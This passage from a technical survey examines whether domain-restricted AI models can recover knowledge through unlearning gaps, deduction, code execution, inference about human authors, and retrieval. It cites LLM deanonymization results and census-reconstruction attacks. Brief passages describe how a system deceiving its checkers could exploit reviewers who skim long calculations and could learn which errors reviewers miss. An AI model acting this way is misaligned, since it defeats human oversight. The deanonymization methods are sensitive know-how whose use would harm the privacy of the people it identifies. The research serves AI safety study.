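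No method reached 0.8 on both measures. The best result at a recall of at least 0.8 came from gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the target answer less likely. On Llama 2 7B, it kept 77% of the other facts, losing roughly 160 of about 700 to remove one. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, but deep unlearning required it to remove more than ten facts in some cases. Most of the facts it lost unnecessarily were other family relationships. On the two larger models, it kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family ones.

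The threshold of 0.8 is generous because, by the definition of a minimal set, the remaining facts stop implying the target only when recall reaches 1. The researchers' search may miss some minimal sets, though, so a measured recall of 0.8 could occasionally correspond to a true recall of 1. On the other hand, they asked the model about each fact separately and applied the rules themselves, so they didn't test whether it could carry out the deduction. In Halpern and Pucella's terms, their method measures implicit knowledge, which a model with a small budget may not be able to use.

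### Larger models and real text

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, repeated the exercise on facts that two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, had learned about the Harry Potter novels. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, for instance, may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly. For each model, the researchers chose as targets the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths (sets of other known facts that together imply the target). They found 3,197 such paths for Qwen and 2,794 for Gemma, or about 30 per target.

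They compared unlearning the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact that a search had found, and the targets plus a *minimum cut*. A minimum cut is the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path found, where the cost of deleting a fact is the model's confidence in it. To score a path, they take the model's confidence in its least certain fact and measure how far unlearning has reduced it. A score of 0 means no reduction on average, and a score of 1 means that every path is broken. The results for gradient ascent were:

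| Model | Facts unlearned | Path score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen | targets and all support | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Qwen | targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma | targets and all support | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma | targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

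After unlearning, Gemma's answers about nearby facts had all changed and it could no longer do the reasoning test. A model in that state breaks every path because it gets the premises wrong, so Gemma's perfect path score does not count as a success. The minimum cut avoided this damage but left Gemma with much of the support for its target facts.

Part of the difficulty is finding the paths by which a model can deduce the missing fact. Wang and colleagues asked each model about the people in a target fact, then decoded its hidden states to find related names absent from its answers. For Gemma, the decoded names raised the number of valid paths found from 828 to 1,376, still only about half of those in a map the researchers had built from the books. A developer who deletes only the supporting facts that appear in the model's answers will miss others.

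Deletion also became less effective as the list of targets grew. With the minimum cut on Qwen, the average path score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. A developer building a domain-restricted model would want to remove far more knowledge than that. This may be easier in one respect, because much of the support for a fact about people comes from other facts about people, which the developer wants to delete anyway. The difficulty would be supporting facts in the subjects the model has to keep.

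In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods with questions that require several facts at once. They used three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and drew on general facts and the Harry Potter books. The questions have six logical forms. One is a chain, such as asking which continent Louis Joseph's country of citizenship is in, instead of asking for the country itself (France). The other five involve applying a general rule to a case, recognising someone under another name, finding what several things have in common, ruling out alternatives, and reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

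Forget quality here means 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before it. The score varied widely with the form of the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent scored 72% on direct questions and 83% on chains, but only 33% on questions that rule out alternatives. A method called attention shifting scored −55% on questions that apply a general rule, which means the model answered more of them correctly than before unlearning.

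An evaluator who asks only direct questions can therefore overestimate how much a model has forgotten. But the figures don't show that models usually rebuild lost facts. In 8 of the 18 combinations of model and method, forgetting was more complete on multi-step questions than on direct ones. A right answer may also be a guess, since someone who has never heard of Louis Joseph might say "Europe" because the name looks French. And most of the multi-step questions start from the forgotten fact and ask what follows from it, so success often means that the fact was still in the weights. The recovery results support this explanation, since attempts to recover the forgotten answers without supplying new information often worked, and often worked better on multi-step questions than on direct ones.

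Damaging a model's ability to reason would also prevent deductions, but a model built for mathematics needs that ability. On the set of general facts, one method applied to Llama-3.1-8B reached a forget quality of 93% but halved the model's score on a broad reasoning test.

### Why a perfect deletion is not enough

These experiments all use imperfect methods, but Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect unlearning would fall short. Exact unlearning, the best any unlearning method can do, leaves a model that nobody can distinguish from one trained without the deleted data. Perfect data filtering produces the same result, so the argument also applies to models that never saw the forbidden material.

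Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into axioms, which are the smallest units, and theorems, which a model can build from them. In their example, the axioms are features of animals. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose the developer forbids tigers and deletes the concept perfectly. The model still has all five features of a tiger because it needs ears, eyes and a tail for the concept of a cat, and size and stripes for the concept of a zebra. Deleting any of these features would also remove one of those other concepts.

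Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiment, and their tiger example leaves out an important step. Six features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the list of features doesn't show which combinations are real animals. A model that has lost the concept of a tiger can describe a big, striped cat, but it cannot tell from the features alone that such a cat exists or what people call it. Shumailov and colleagues mainly have in mind a user who supplies the missing definition in the prompt. Without such a user, the argument is strongest for subjects like mathematics, where the axioms determine which statements are theorems.

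### What written steps add

A model that has all the premises may still fail to combine them if it has to answer at once. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do the same number of sequential operations before starting its answer whether the chain has three premises or three hundred. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that this limits a transformer without intermediate steps to a class of problems called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, including gates that take a majority vote, as long as the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. The proof assumes that the number of digits in the transformer's internal calculations grows at most with the logarithm of the input length.

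Long deductions probably fall outside TC⁰. One example is deciding whether one person descends from another by following parent-to-child links through a large network. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ circuits cannot do this in general, but nobody has proved it.

A reasoning trace loosens the limit because the model can use each step it has written to compute the next. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps, assuming idealised attention and a slightly modified architecture. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can track any system with a fixed number of states, such as the order of five cups during a long series of swaps. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve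 exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Computing the deductive closure of a family tree is in P. With 11 kinds of relationship and 100 people, there are only 11 × 100 × 100 = 110,000 possible triples, so the process ends after at most that many additions. A trace can therefore, in principle, reach every fact that the 48 rules imply. The theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also concern how difficulty grows with the length of a problem. A large model may well combine two or three premises without writing anything down, so switching off reasoning does not guarantee that it will miss a short deduction.

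### What running code adds

A model that made no mistakes could compute anything a program can, given a long enough reasoning trace. But a program uses less compute and does not make calculation errors. One line of code prints all 846 digits of 7¹⁰⁰⁰, whereas a model doing long multiplication would need more than a hundred thousand single-digit multiplications.

Programs also make it practical to try every possibility. Suppose the model's *sandbox*, the isolated computer on which its code runs, holds a file with a fingerprint of a bank customer's nine-digit number, produced by a standard hash function. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A program can still find the number by computing the fingerprint of each nine-digit number until one matches, which takes less than 17 minutes at a million numbers a second. The customer number was an implied fact because the fingerprint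 determines it, unless two numbers share the same fingerprint.

A model can also use code to check its guesses. If it proposes two factors of a large number, multiplying them shows whether they are correct. If it proposes a formula, a program can test it on ten thousand cases, which gives good evidence but not a proof. Checks like these make unreliable guesses useful, because the model can discard the wrong ones before answering.

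Code can also read whatever the sandbox contains, and even an ordinary sandbox contains information about the outside world. A typical Linux system has a clock that gives today's date, a time-zone database that lists cities and countries, and source files with programmers' names and email addresses. To claim that a mathematics model cannot obtain such facts, a developer would have to remove these files as well.

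### Models that stop at a date

To test deduction properly, researchers need a model that never stored the answer. Models trained only on old text come close, because later discoveries should be missing from their weights and history shows what someone with the same knowledge eventually found. Telling a current model to act as if it were 1913 is a poor substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions do not reliably keep later knowledge out, especially when that knowledge is related to the question only through cause and effect.

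*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It mentions a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. It also suggests testing whether models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. It reports no results for either idea.

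Levine and colleagues tested whether models like talkie can write programs in Python, a language that appeared some sixty years after the models' training cutoff. The models saw a few example programs and had a hundred attempts at each problem. They solved far fewer problems than models with the same design trained on web text, though results improved slowly with model size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encoded text by shifting each letter forward by five, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions, although one changed character is weak evidence.

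The GPT-1900 project comes closer to Hassabis's question. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, its developer trained a model on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason about observations that the physics of the time could not explain. These included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

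That score is hard to interpret as a measure of discovery, partly because the evaluation gave the model the puzzling observations, so it did not have to notice the problem. More seriously, the model may have read part of the solution. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the physics models were built on a model with additional training on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck had proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed amounts, the idea Einstein used in 1905 to explain the photoelectric effect. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* adds that the standard base model includes some data from after 1900, and describes a separate line of models built without it. Training also passed on some of the modern explanation if a grader used it to decide which answers to reward.

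Later text can get into these models when a library's records misdate a book or an old text has a modern introduction. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie contains the fact that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, even though its developers had filtered the corpus for anachronisms. Modern software for reading scanned pages can also insert modern facts, so Talkie's developers used older software despite its many errors.

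In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from its 54 billion tokens of text. When they taught it to follow instructions, they accepted only answers whose words came from a historical source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". They still say that removing all later text is difficult.

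To check the cutoff, Luo and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's probabilities changed comparatively little across the whole period. Levine and colleagues saw a similar drop for talkie, using nearly 5,000 events. But an average over many events is weak evidence about any one of them, and talkie passes this test even though it contains information about Roosevelt. In a test of discovery, a single leaked paper on the right subject could spoil the result.

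### Where deduction breaks down

Long deductions are error-prone because one wrong step can invalidate all the later ones. If each step is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and the model never corrects one, a chain of ten steps succeeds 82% of the time and a chain of a hundred only 13%. Wang and colleagues' path score doesn't reflect this effect because it is based only on the weakest fact in a path. A path of three facts, each held with 90% confidence, would score 90%, though the chance that all three are right is about 73% if they are independent. Checking intermediate results helps a great deal, but many facts about people can't be checked the way a factorization can, by multiplying the factors.

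Flawless reasoning can also leave several conclusions that fit the evidence equally well. If a model knows only that Wyatt's mother is one of Omar's three sisters, it will pick the right sister only a third of the time, however long it reasons. Scientific discoveries often begin in a similar position. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that discoveries often come from plausible guesses rather than straightforward deduction, and that the conjectures within a model's reach include falsehoods as well as discoveries. In mathematics, a proof can identify the true conjecture, but in physics somebody usually has to run an experiment, which a model without tools cannot do.

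Trying every possibility works only when there are few enough of them, and each additional unknown bit doubles the number. The program that took 17 minutes to find a nine-digit customer number would take about 32,000 years to find one with eighteen digits. Each bit of reliable information from clues halves the search, so twenty bits, a third of what it takes to specify the eighteen-digit number, would cut the 32,000 years to eleven days.

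## Inferring facts about humans from data that is not about them

A model trained only on mathematics and source code still learns from text that people wrote. The text contains traces of its writers, and the model may be able to infer facts about them from those traces.

How much a model can infer about humans from such data depends on whether the facts are *general* or *particular*. Almost any large body of human writing contains evidence about general facts, such as that humans exist, make mistakes and can be misled, and this evidence accumulates as the corpus grows. Particular facts include who is reading the model's answer and what that person wants. Singling out one living person takes about 33 bits of information (log₂ of eight billion), which must come from something that depends on that person. For a reader who first appears after training, that is usually the context, such as the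 wording of a question or the attached files.

General facts about people can be enough for a system to cause harm. A system trying to hide an error from a checker does not need to know who the checker is if it knows that checkers tend to skim long calculations.

### What mathematics and code reveal about their authors

A hypothetical careful reasoner has read only mathematics and code and knows nothing about biology. A clue supports an explanation to the extent that the explanation makes the clue more likely than rival explanations do.

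Nearly every numeral in the corpus is written in base ten. Ten has no special mathematical advantage, and twelve divides more conveniently, so the reasoner may guess that the authors have ten of something to count on. Suppose it gives this guess a 5% probability beforehand and thinks that ten-fingered authors are five times as likely as others to write in base ten. The probability then rises to only about 21%. One influential group may have picked ten for reasons unrelated to bodies, and everyone else may have copied it. Ten-fingered people also don't always use base ten, since the Babylonians wrote in base sixty.

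Code also contains hexadecimal numbers, which use the letters A to F for the last six of their sixteen digits. The code's writers evidently used ten digits before they needed sixteen. Programs convert binary numbers to decimal before printing them, which suggests that something other than the machine reads the output, though it could be another program that expects decimal.

A reasoner can learn more from units about the writers' planet than about the writers themselves. Code that handles dates uses 86,400 seconds in a day and a leap-year rule that makes the average year 365.2425 days long. Few people would choose that fraction freely, but a planet with such a year would explain it. A calendar invented for a game would also explain it, although it would be odd for thousands of unrelated programs to share one. In calculus exercises, objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared and five-metre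 ladders lean against walls. If the corpus includes the modern definitions of the metre and the second, the reasoner can convert these figures into absolute sizes and guess that the writers climb a few metres at a time, though textbook authors may choose ladders because they form right-angled triangles.

Names such as Fermat and Noether appear beside theorems and at the head of papers, which suggests that there are many separate authors and that they care who proved what. Few names keep appearing on new papers for more than about sixty years, so a model might conclude that authors die, though they might instead retire or change their names. A name also need not belong to one person. Nicolas Bourbaki, for example, was the pseudonym of a group of mostly French mathematicians who published for decades.

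Compilers ignore the comments in a program, so they must be meant for another reader. A comment like "not sure why this works" suggests that the writer loses track of things, or at least that the next reader was not there when the writer made the choice. The timestamps on code changes cluster during the day, with a gap every night and a dip at weekends. This pattern could come from authors who need rest, but also from an employer's rules or a shared machine available only at certain hours.

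A model could infer facts about people from code even if a developer deleted all the comments. Programs ask for confirmation before they delete a file, and browsers contain code that warns about web addresses that imitate well-known ones. The simplest explanation is that users press the wrong button and mistake fake addresses for real ones. A confirmation step could also guard against a faulty keyboard, and the warnings could protect other programs, but neither alternative explains both features very well.

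Proof length is weaker evidence. Authors break long proofs into lemmas and repeat definitions from a few pages back, which helps readers who can hold only a little in mind, but a machine with limited memory would need the same help. Short lemmas are also easier to reuse, and journals limit the number of pages. The reasoner can therefore be fairly confident that the readers have limited memory, but it learns little about what kind of reader they are.

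Typing errors give more specific evidence. Swapped letters, as in "teh", and letters replaced by their neighbours on a keyboard suggest that people wrote the text by pressing keys with their fingers. Scanning software makes different errors, such as reading "m" as "rn", and a model that attributed these to the writers would draw false conclusions about them. For a system trying to deceive its checkers, the most useful errors are those that reviewers missed. Published corrections and the histories of software bugs list thousands of these, often with the dates of the mistake and the repair. A bug that lasted ten years may have been hard to see, or nobody may have looked at that part of the program.

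Several weak clues can make a strong case if they are independent. Three such clues that each favoured ten-fingered authors by a factor of five would raise the 5% guess to 87%. But the reasoner should count base-ten notation and units that go up in powers of ten as one clue, because the units follow from the notation.

A model could probably infer the general facts about humans from such a corpus. The corpus contains a huge number of clues that its authors exist and make mistakes, and code written to protect users makes it fairly clear that users can be misled. It contains far less evidence about human bodies and none about who is reading today. This example is biased, though, because anyone who works through it already knows about humans, so each step looks easier than it would be for a reasoner that had never encountered one.

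### How little data might be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a powerful enough reasoner would need far less data than a library holds. In the story, stars begin to flicker and deliver one bit a second to an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The first message is 4,194,304 bits long and takes about a month and a half to arrive. It is a single frame of something like a video, and the frames come ten years apart. In the time between frames, physicists work out that the picture is a projection from a five-dimensional space and find equations for how objects in it move.

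Millennia later, the frames show creatures arranging their tentacles to teach the humans a word for "rock". The humans conclude that the senders have underestimated them and are not very bright. They work out how such creatures might have evolved, guess at their psychology, and eventually persuade them to allow access to their internet.

In Yudkowsky's story, the humans stand for an AI and the slow-witted senders for its makers. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have come up with general relativity as a hypothesis worth considering by the third frame. He accepts that the data limit what anyone can deduce, since an extra bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but he argues that this limit is far higher than people assume. If each bit halves the number of candidates, 33 well-chosen bits are enough to identify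 a person, and the first frame alone contains more than four million bits.

In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that the frames would contain the wrong kind of information. The first few would reveal a lot, such as that objects exist and that the one shown accelerates, but each later frame would mostly confirm what the reasoner already expected.

The frames also fit many theories. The apple may fall because masses attract each other, because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Attraction between masses is not the most natural explanation, since it requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture, and two apples falling side by side show no sign of attracting each other.

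Two apples do attract each other, but too weakly to see. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. In ten seconds the force would move them roughly a billionth of a metre, which is far too little for a webcam to detect (titotal's estimate is about ten times too small). To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. titotal adds that the apple and grass pictures in the post are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's, so no reasoner could correctly deduce either law from them.

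Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly about what the claim means. Yudkowsky says that general relativity would be under consideration and perhaps not the leading theory, while titotal takes him to mean that the reasoner would find it fairly likely. titotal grants that a reasoner could think of masses attracting each other. But an absence claim depends on whether the reasoner can tell the right theory from its rivals, and titotal has the better case on that question. The laws of physics would fit into a few thousand bits and a photograph has millions, but a bit helps only if the rival theories predict different values for it, however much computing power the reasoner has. Heninger and Johnson (2023) make the general point in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that a limit on a mind with unlimited computing power also applies to every weaker one.

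Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible when the data can rule out wrong theories. According to *superintelligence and physical law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a program that searches for simple formulas found the equation for a double pendulum's energy after analyzing data on its motion for a few hours. A double pendulum swings through a wide range of positions and speeds, so a wrong formula soon fails to fit the data. The same post says that the program could not find Newton's laws from three frames of a falling apple.

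For general facts, a corpus of mathematics and code is more like the pendulum data. It has billions of words by millions of authors in different circumstances, so an explanation that fits the typing errors may fail on the bug histories. titotal's objection is much stronger for the details of human psychology, because the corpus was not collected to distinguish between theories of the mind and the reasoner cannot experiment on the people who wrote it.

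The story does not address this difficulty. Its humans learn most about the senders' minds after the senders start trying to talk to them, so the data are then about the senders. They also have evolutionary psychologists, whose field draws on knowledge of humans and other animals. A reasoner trained only on mathematics has no other minds to compare with. Language Log's *Alien Encounter at Penn* (2016) warns that signals from aliens might fall outside the range people expect from their experience with fellow humans. A reasoner with no experience of humans would have the same problem with human signals, and less knowledge to start from.

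### Hubinger's science-only AI

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger discussed a system of this kind, which he called *STEM AI*. Its developers would train it purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. He shared Kumar and Garrabrant's hope that it would be less able to trick people, and added that modelling agents such as humans might make a system more likely to become an agent itself.

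In addition to limiting the training data, Hubinger's proposal uses *transparency tools*, methods for examining a model's internal workings, to make sure that the model is not thinking about anything outside its subject. If mathematics and code do reveal general facts about their authors, the developer would have to rely heavily on these tools, because deleting the clues would mean deleting the subject. The tools would have to distinguish thoughts about why a proof is hard from thoughts about why people find it hard, and the difference may be subtle.

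He also saw a risk that a system that reasons only about scientific questions might still build another model that reasons about more than science. He thought the best possible STEM AI would probably pursue goals that conflict with human interests, so he hoped that the lack of human models would make this easier to prevent during training. Because the system's safety depends on its not modelling people, nobody could use it to study how to make AI serve people, yet it could produce technology that makes more dangerous AI easier to build. He noted that purely scientific results, such as cures for major illnesses, could still be very valuable.

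### Personal facts from ordinary text

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well nine language models could infer personal attributes of authors from their writing. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asked the models to infer up to eight attributes of each author, such as age, location and income. GPT-4, the most accurate model, was right 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% of the time within three guesses. Its first-guess accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex.

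The researchers' judgements served as the correct answers. They had read the same comments, could see which Reddit communities the comments came from, and could search the web for the hardest cases. The scores therefore measure agreement with well-informed human readers, who may have been wrong about some commenters. The researchers also chose communities where people were likely to reveal facts about themselves.

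In one example, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the commenter lives in Melbourne. A hook turn is a right turn that a driver starts from the left-hand side of the road, and Melbourne is known for it. The inference takes only one step, but it needs a stored fact about Melbourne. A domain-restricted model without that fact would infer little more than that the commenter goes through a junction on the way to work.

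Removing explicit clues did not stop these inferences. After commercial software deleted every place name and address it could detect, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. The text still contained regional slang and references to local customs, which GPT-4 had learned to associate with particular places.

Later systems combine such attributes to identify the person. AutoProfiler, a 2025 system by Du and colleagues, uses four cooperating models to profile pseudonymous accounts. It reached 85–92% accuracy on attributes, but its developers still looked for the real people by hand. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) automated that step. The researchers took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, summarised their posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the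 summaries to a model with web search. The model correctly named 226 users (67%) and gave 25 wrong names. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

The same system also identified scientists from published interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted to protect them. It identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, as far as the researchers could tell by checking the matches manually.

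Lermen and colleagues also ran a test without live web search. A program had to match each of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, which takes about 16 bits of information if all the accounts are equally likely. It guessed only when it was confident enough for 99% of its guesses to be right. Under this condition, a method that predates language models found 0.1% of the matches, and one that compared numerical summaries of the profiles found 4.4%. Adding a language model to compare the best candidates raised this to 36.0% with low reasoning effort and 45.1% with high effort.

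Users were easier to match when their profiles shared more clues, much as theory predicts. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' posts about films into two artificial profiles and tried to match them. At a setting where 90% of guesses were right, they matched 3.1% of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. They warn that their success rates are probably too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous, since a user who links to a LinkedIn page is not hiding. They also cannot rule out that the models had memorised some of the posts, though memorisation alone would not explain why more reasoning helped.

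Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, showed a model one text and asked who wrote it, without giving it search tools or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

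These successes depended on how much the model had probably read by the same author. Desai and colleagues gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, the authors' names and asked how well it knew them. It then identified 92% of the stories by authors it said it knew well, 20% of those by authors it knew moderately well, and none of the 91 stories by authors it did not know. Reasoning helped Fable 5.2 most with Reddit users it knew slightly. Raising its reasoning effort from low to maximum increased accuracy from 8% to 38% for these users, but only from 88% to 89% for those it knew very well.

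Models can also rely on stereotypes instead of evidence. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models misjudged authors' ages when the writing did not match what people expect of that age. The study used only three texts, too few to estimate how common such errors are, but it shows that an inference from general facts to a particular person can fail when that person is unlike the average.

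All of these models were trained on a vast amount of human writing. Their results show how well a model with extensive knowledge of people can place a new text, but give little idea of what a domain-restricted model could do with the same text. Opus 5.5's score of zero for unfamiliar authors suggests that particular facts are hard to infer without stored knowledge of the person, although those tests used one text at a time and no tools. A direct test would train a model on only mathematics and code, give it a few pages of ordinary human writing, and measure what it could infer about the author.

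### Individual records from published totals

A model can sometimes infer facts about individuals from statistics without any stored knowledge of people. Suppose each of *n* people has a secret value, 0 or 1, such as whether they have a certain disease. An agency publishes only how many people in various groups have a 1, and it alters each count by up to E to protect them. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that these alterations protect almost nobody if there are enough counts and E is too small.

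The simplest version assumes that the agency publishes a count for every possible group. An attacker looks for any list of zeros and ones that fits all the published counts to within E. The people whom this list wrongly marks as 1 form one of these groups. Their true count is 0, so their published count is at most E, and the list's count is at most E more than that. The list therefore wrongly marks at most 2E people as 1. By the same argument, it wrongly marks at most 2E people as 0, so it is wrong about at most 4E people in total. With 1,000 people and counts off by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right.

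No agency could publish a count for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that counts for somewhat more than *n* random groups are enough. An ordinary computer can then recover nearly all the values, provided the errors in the counts are small compared with the square root of *n*. In a town of 10,000 people, that means errors well below 100.

The 2010 US census was a large-scale example. According to Census Bureau slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), the Bureau collected about 1.5 billion confidential data points on 308,745,538 people and published more than 150 billion statistics, or about a hundred for each data point. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), researchers used published tables to rebuild a record for each of those people, giving their census block (the smallest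 area in the tables), sex, age group, race and ethnicity. According to the slides, the rebuilt records matched the confidential data for 91.8% of the population. In 65% of blocks, only one set of records could have produced the published tables, so an outsider could be sure the reconstruction was correct without seeing the confidential data.

Critics dispute how impressive this is. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), which builds on a point by the historian Steven Ruggles, argues that reconstructing most blocks takes only a few table lookups and simple arithmetic. For example, if the table for Asian residents of a block lists one man aged 40 to 44 and nobody else, that entry already contains most of a record. This is a fair objection to calling the attack sophisticated, but it also means that the records were easier to recover from the tables. The paper also notes that the Bureau built the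 tables from data it had already altered to protect respondents, and suggests that the Bureau switched to age groups because exact ages were hard to recover.

Ruggles and David Van Riper raised a different objection in 2022, arguing that most of the matches in the Bureau's earlier experiment could have occurred by chance, because a guessed age and sex will often fit someone in the block. This weakens an overall match rate as evidence, but it does not apply to blocks where the tables allow only one solution. Even in those blocks, the attacker has a record without a name and needs another list, such as a commercial database, to identify the person.

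The program that solves for the records would work just as well if the columns had meaningless labels. The census is therefore the only measured case here that does not depend on a model's earlier knowledge of people, but the program's input is entirely counts of people. A mathematics corpus contains nothing comparable unless the developer leaves such tables in, perhaps as exercises in a statistics textbook.

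## Looking up missing facts with search and retrieval

When a model recalls, deduces or infers a fact, it uses only what is already in its weights and context. *Retrieval* (searching the web or a document collection, or opening a file) adds new information to the context.

The questions a model can answer then depend on what the source contains and on whether the model can find, understand and use the right passage. A model that knows little about a subject can have trouble with each of these steps.

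### From a gap to an answer

A model has to detect that a fact is missing before it can look it up. Suppose a model has learned mathematics but nothing about people, and someone asks it to schedule a nine-hour examination. It has no reason to search for how long people can go without food, because it hasn't learned that they eat. Its timetable might have no clashes but still be unusable because it leaves no time for meals.

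A model can notice that it is missing a fact much more easily when the question mentions the missing thing. If a model with a search engine reads a Reddit comment about a "hook turn", it doesn't need to know that Melbourne is famous for them, because it can search for the unfamiliar phrase.

Writing a query is harder without the right word, but a description often works. The model in Shumailov and colleagues' example, which has lost the concept of a tiger, could search for "big striped cat" and learn that such an animal exists and what people call it. Even a bad query may return the vocabulary for a better one. If each query has a 30% chance of finding the right page, five independent queries have an 83% chance that at least one will find it. But the queries are not independent if the model keeps making the same mistake about what to look for.

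The model then has to understand the page. A page about hook turns mentions trams and traffic lights, and a model that doesn't know these words must look them up too, which leads to more unfamiliar words. Definitions overlap, so this process should end eventually, but the model may fill its context first. A model that lacks most everyday knowledge may need to read hundreds of pages to learn what a model missing only one fact could learn from one. It also has less background knowledge to help it spot a joke or a mistake.

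Combining information from several pages takes some sense of which details matter. For example, a reader needs to know how common hook turns and traffic lights are to recognize that a hook turn is good evidence of where someone lives, while a traffic light is almost none.

As a rough model, the chance that the missing fact reaches the answer is

P(answer) = P(notice) × P(find, if noticed) × P(use, if found)

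If a model detects one in five gaps in its knowledge, finds the right passage 90% of the time, and then uses it correctly 90% of the time, it will supply the missing fact in about 16% of cases. If the user points out the gap, the figure rises to 81%. Most question-answering tests point out the gap, so a high score doesn't show that a model would look up the same fact unprompted.

### Filtering a subject out of the training data

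The best evidence on how a model uses new text about a subject it doesn't know comes from models that never learned the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training data. The models differed in whether, and how, the researchers had filtered that data to remove biology that might be relevant to biological weapons. The researchers measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

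The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. The weak filter used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 5.0%. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

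Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

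| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

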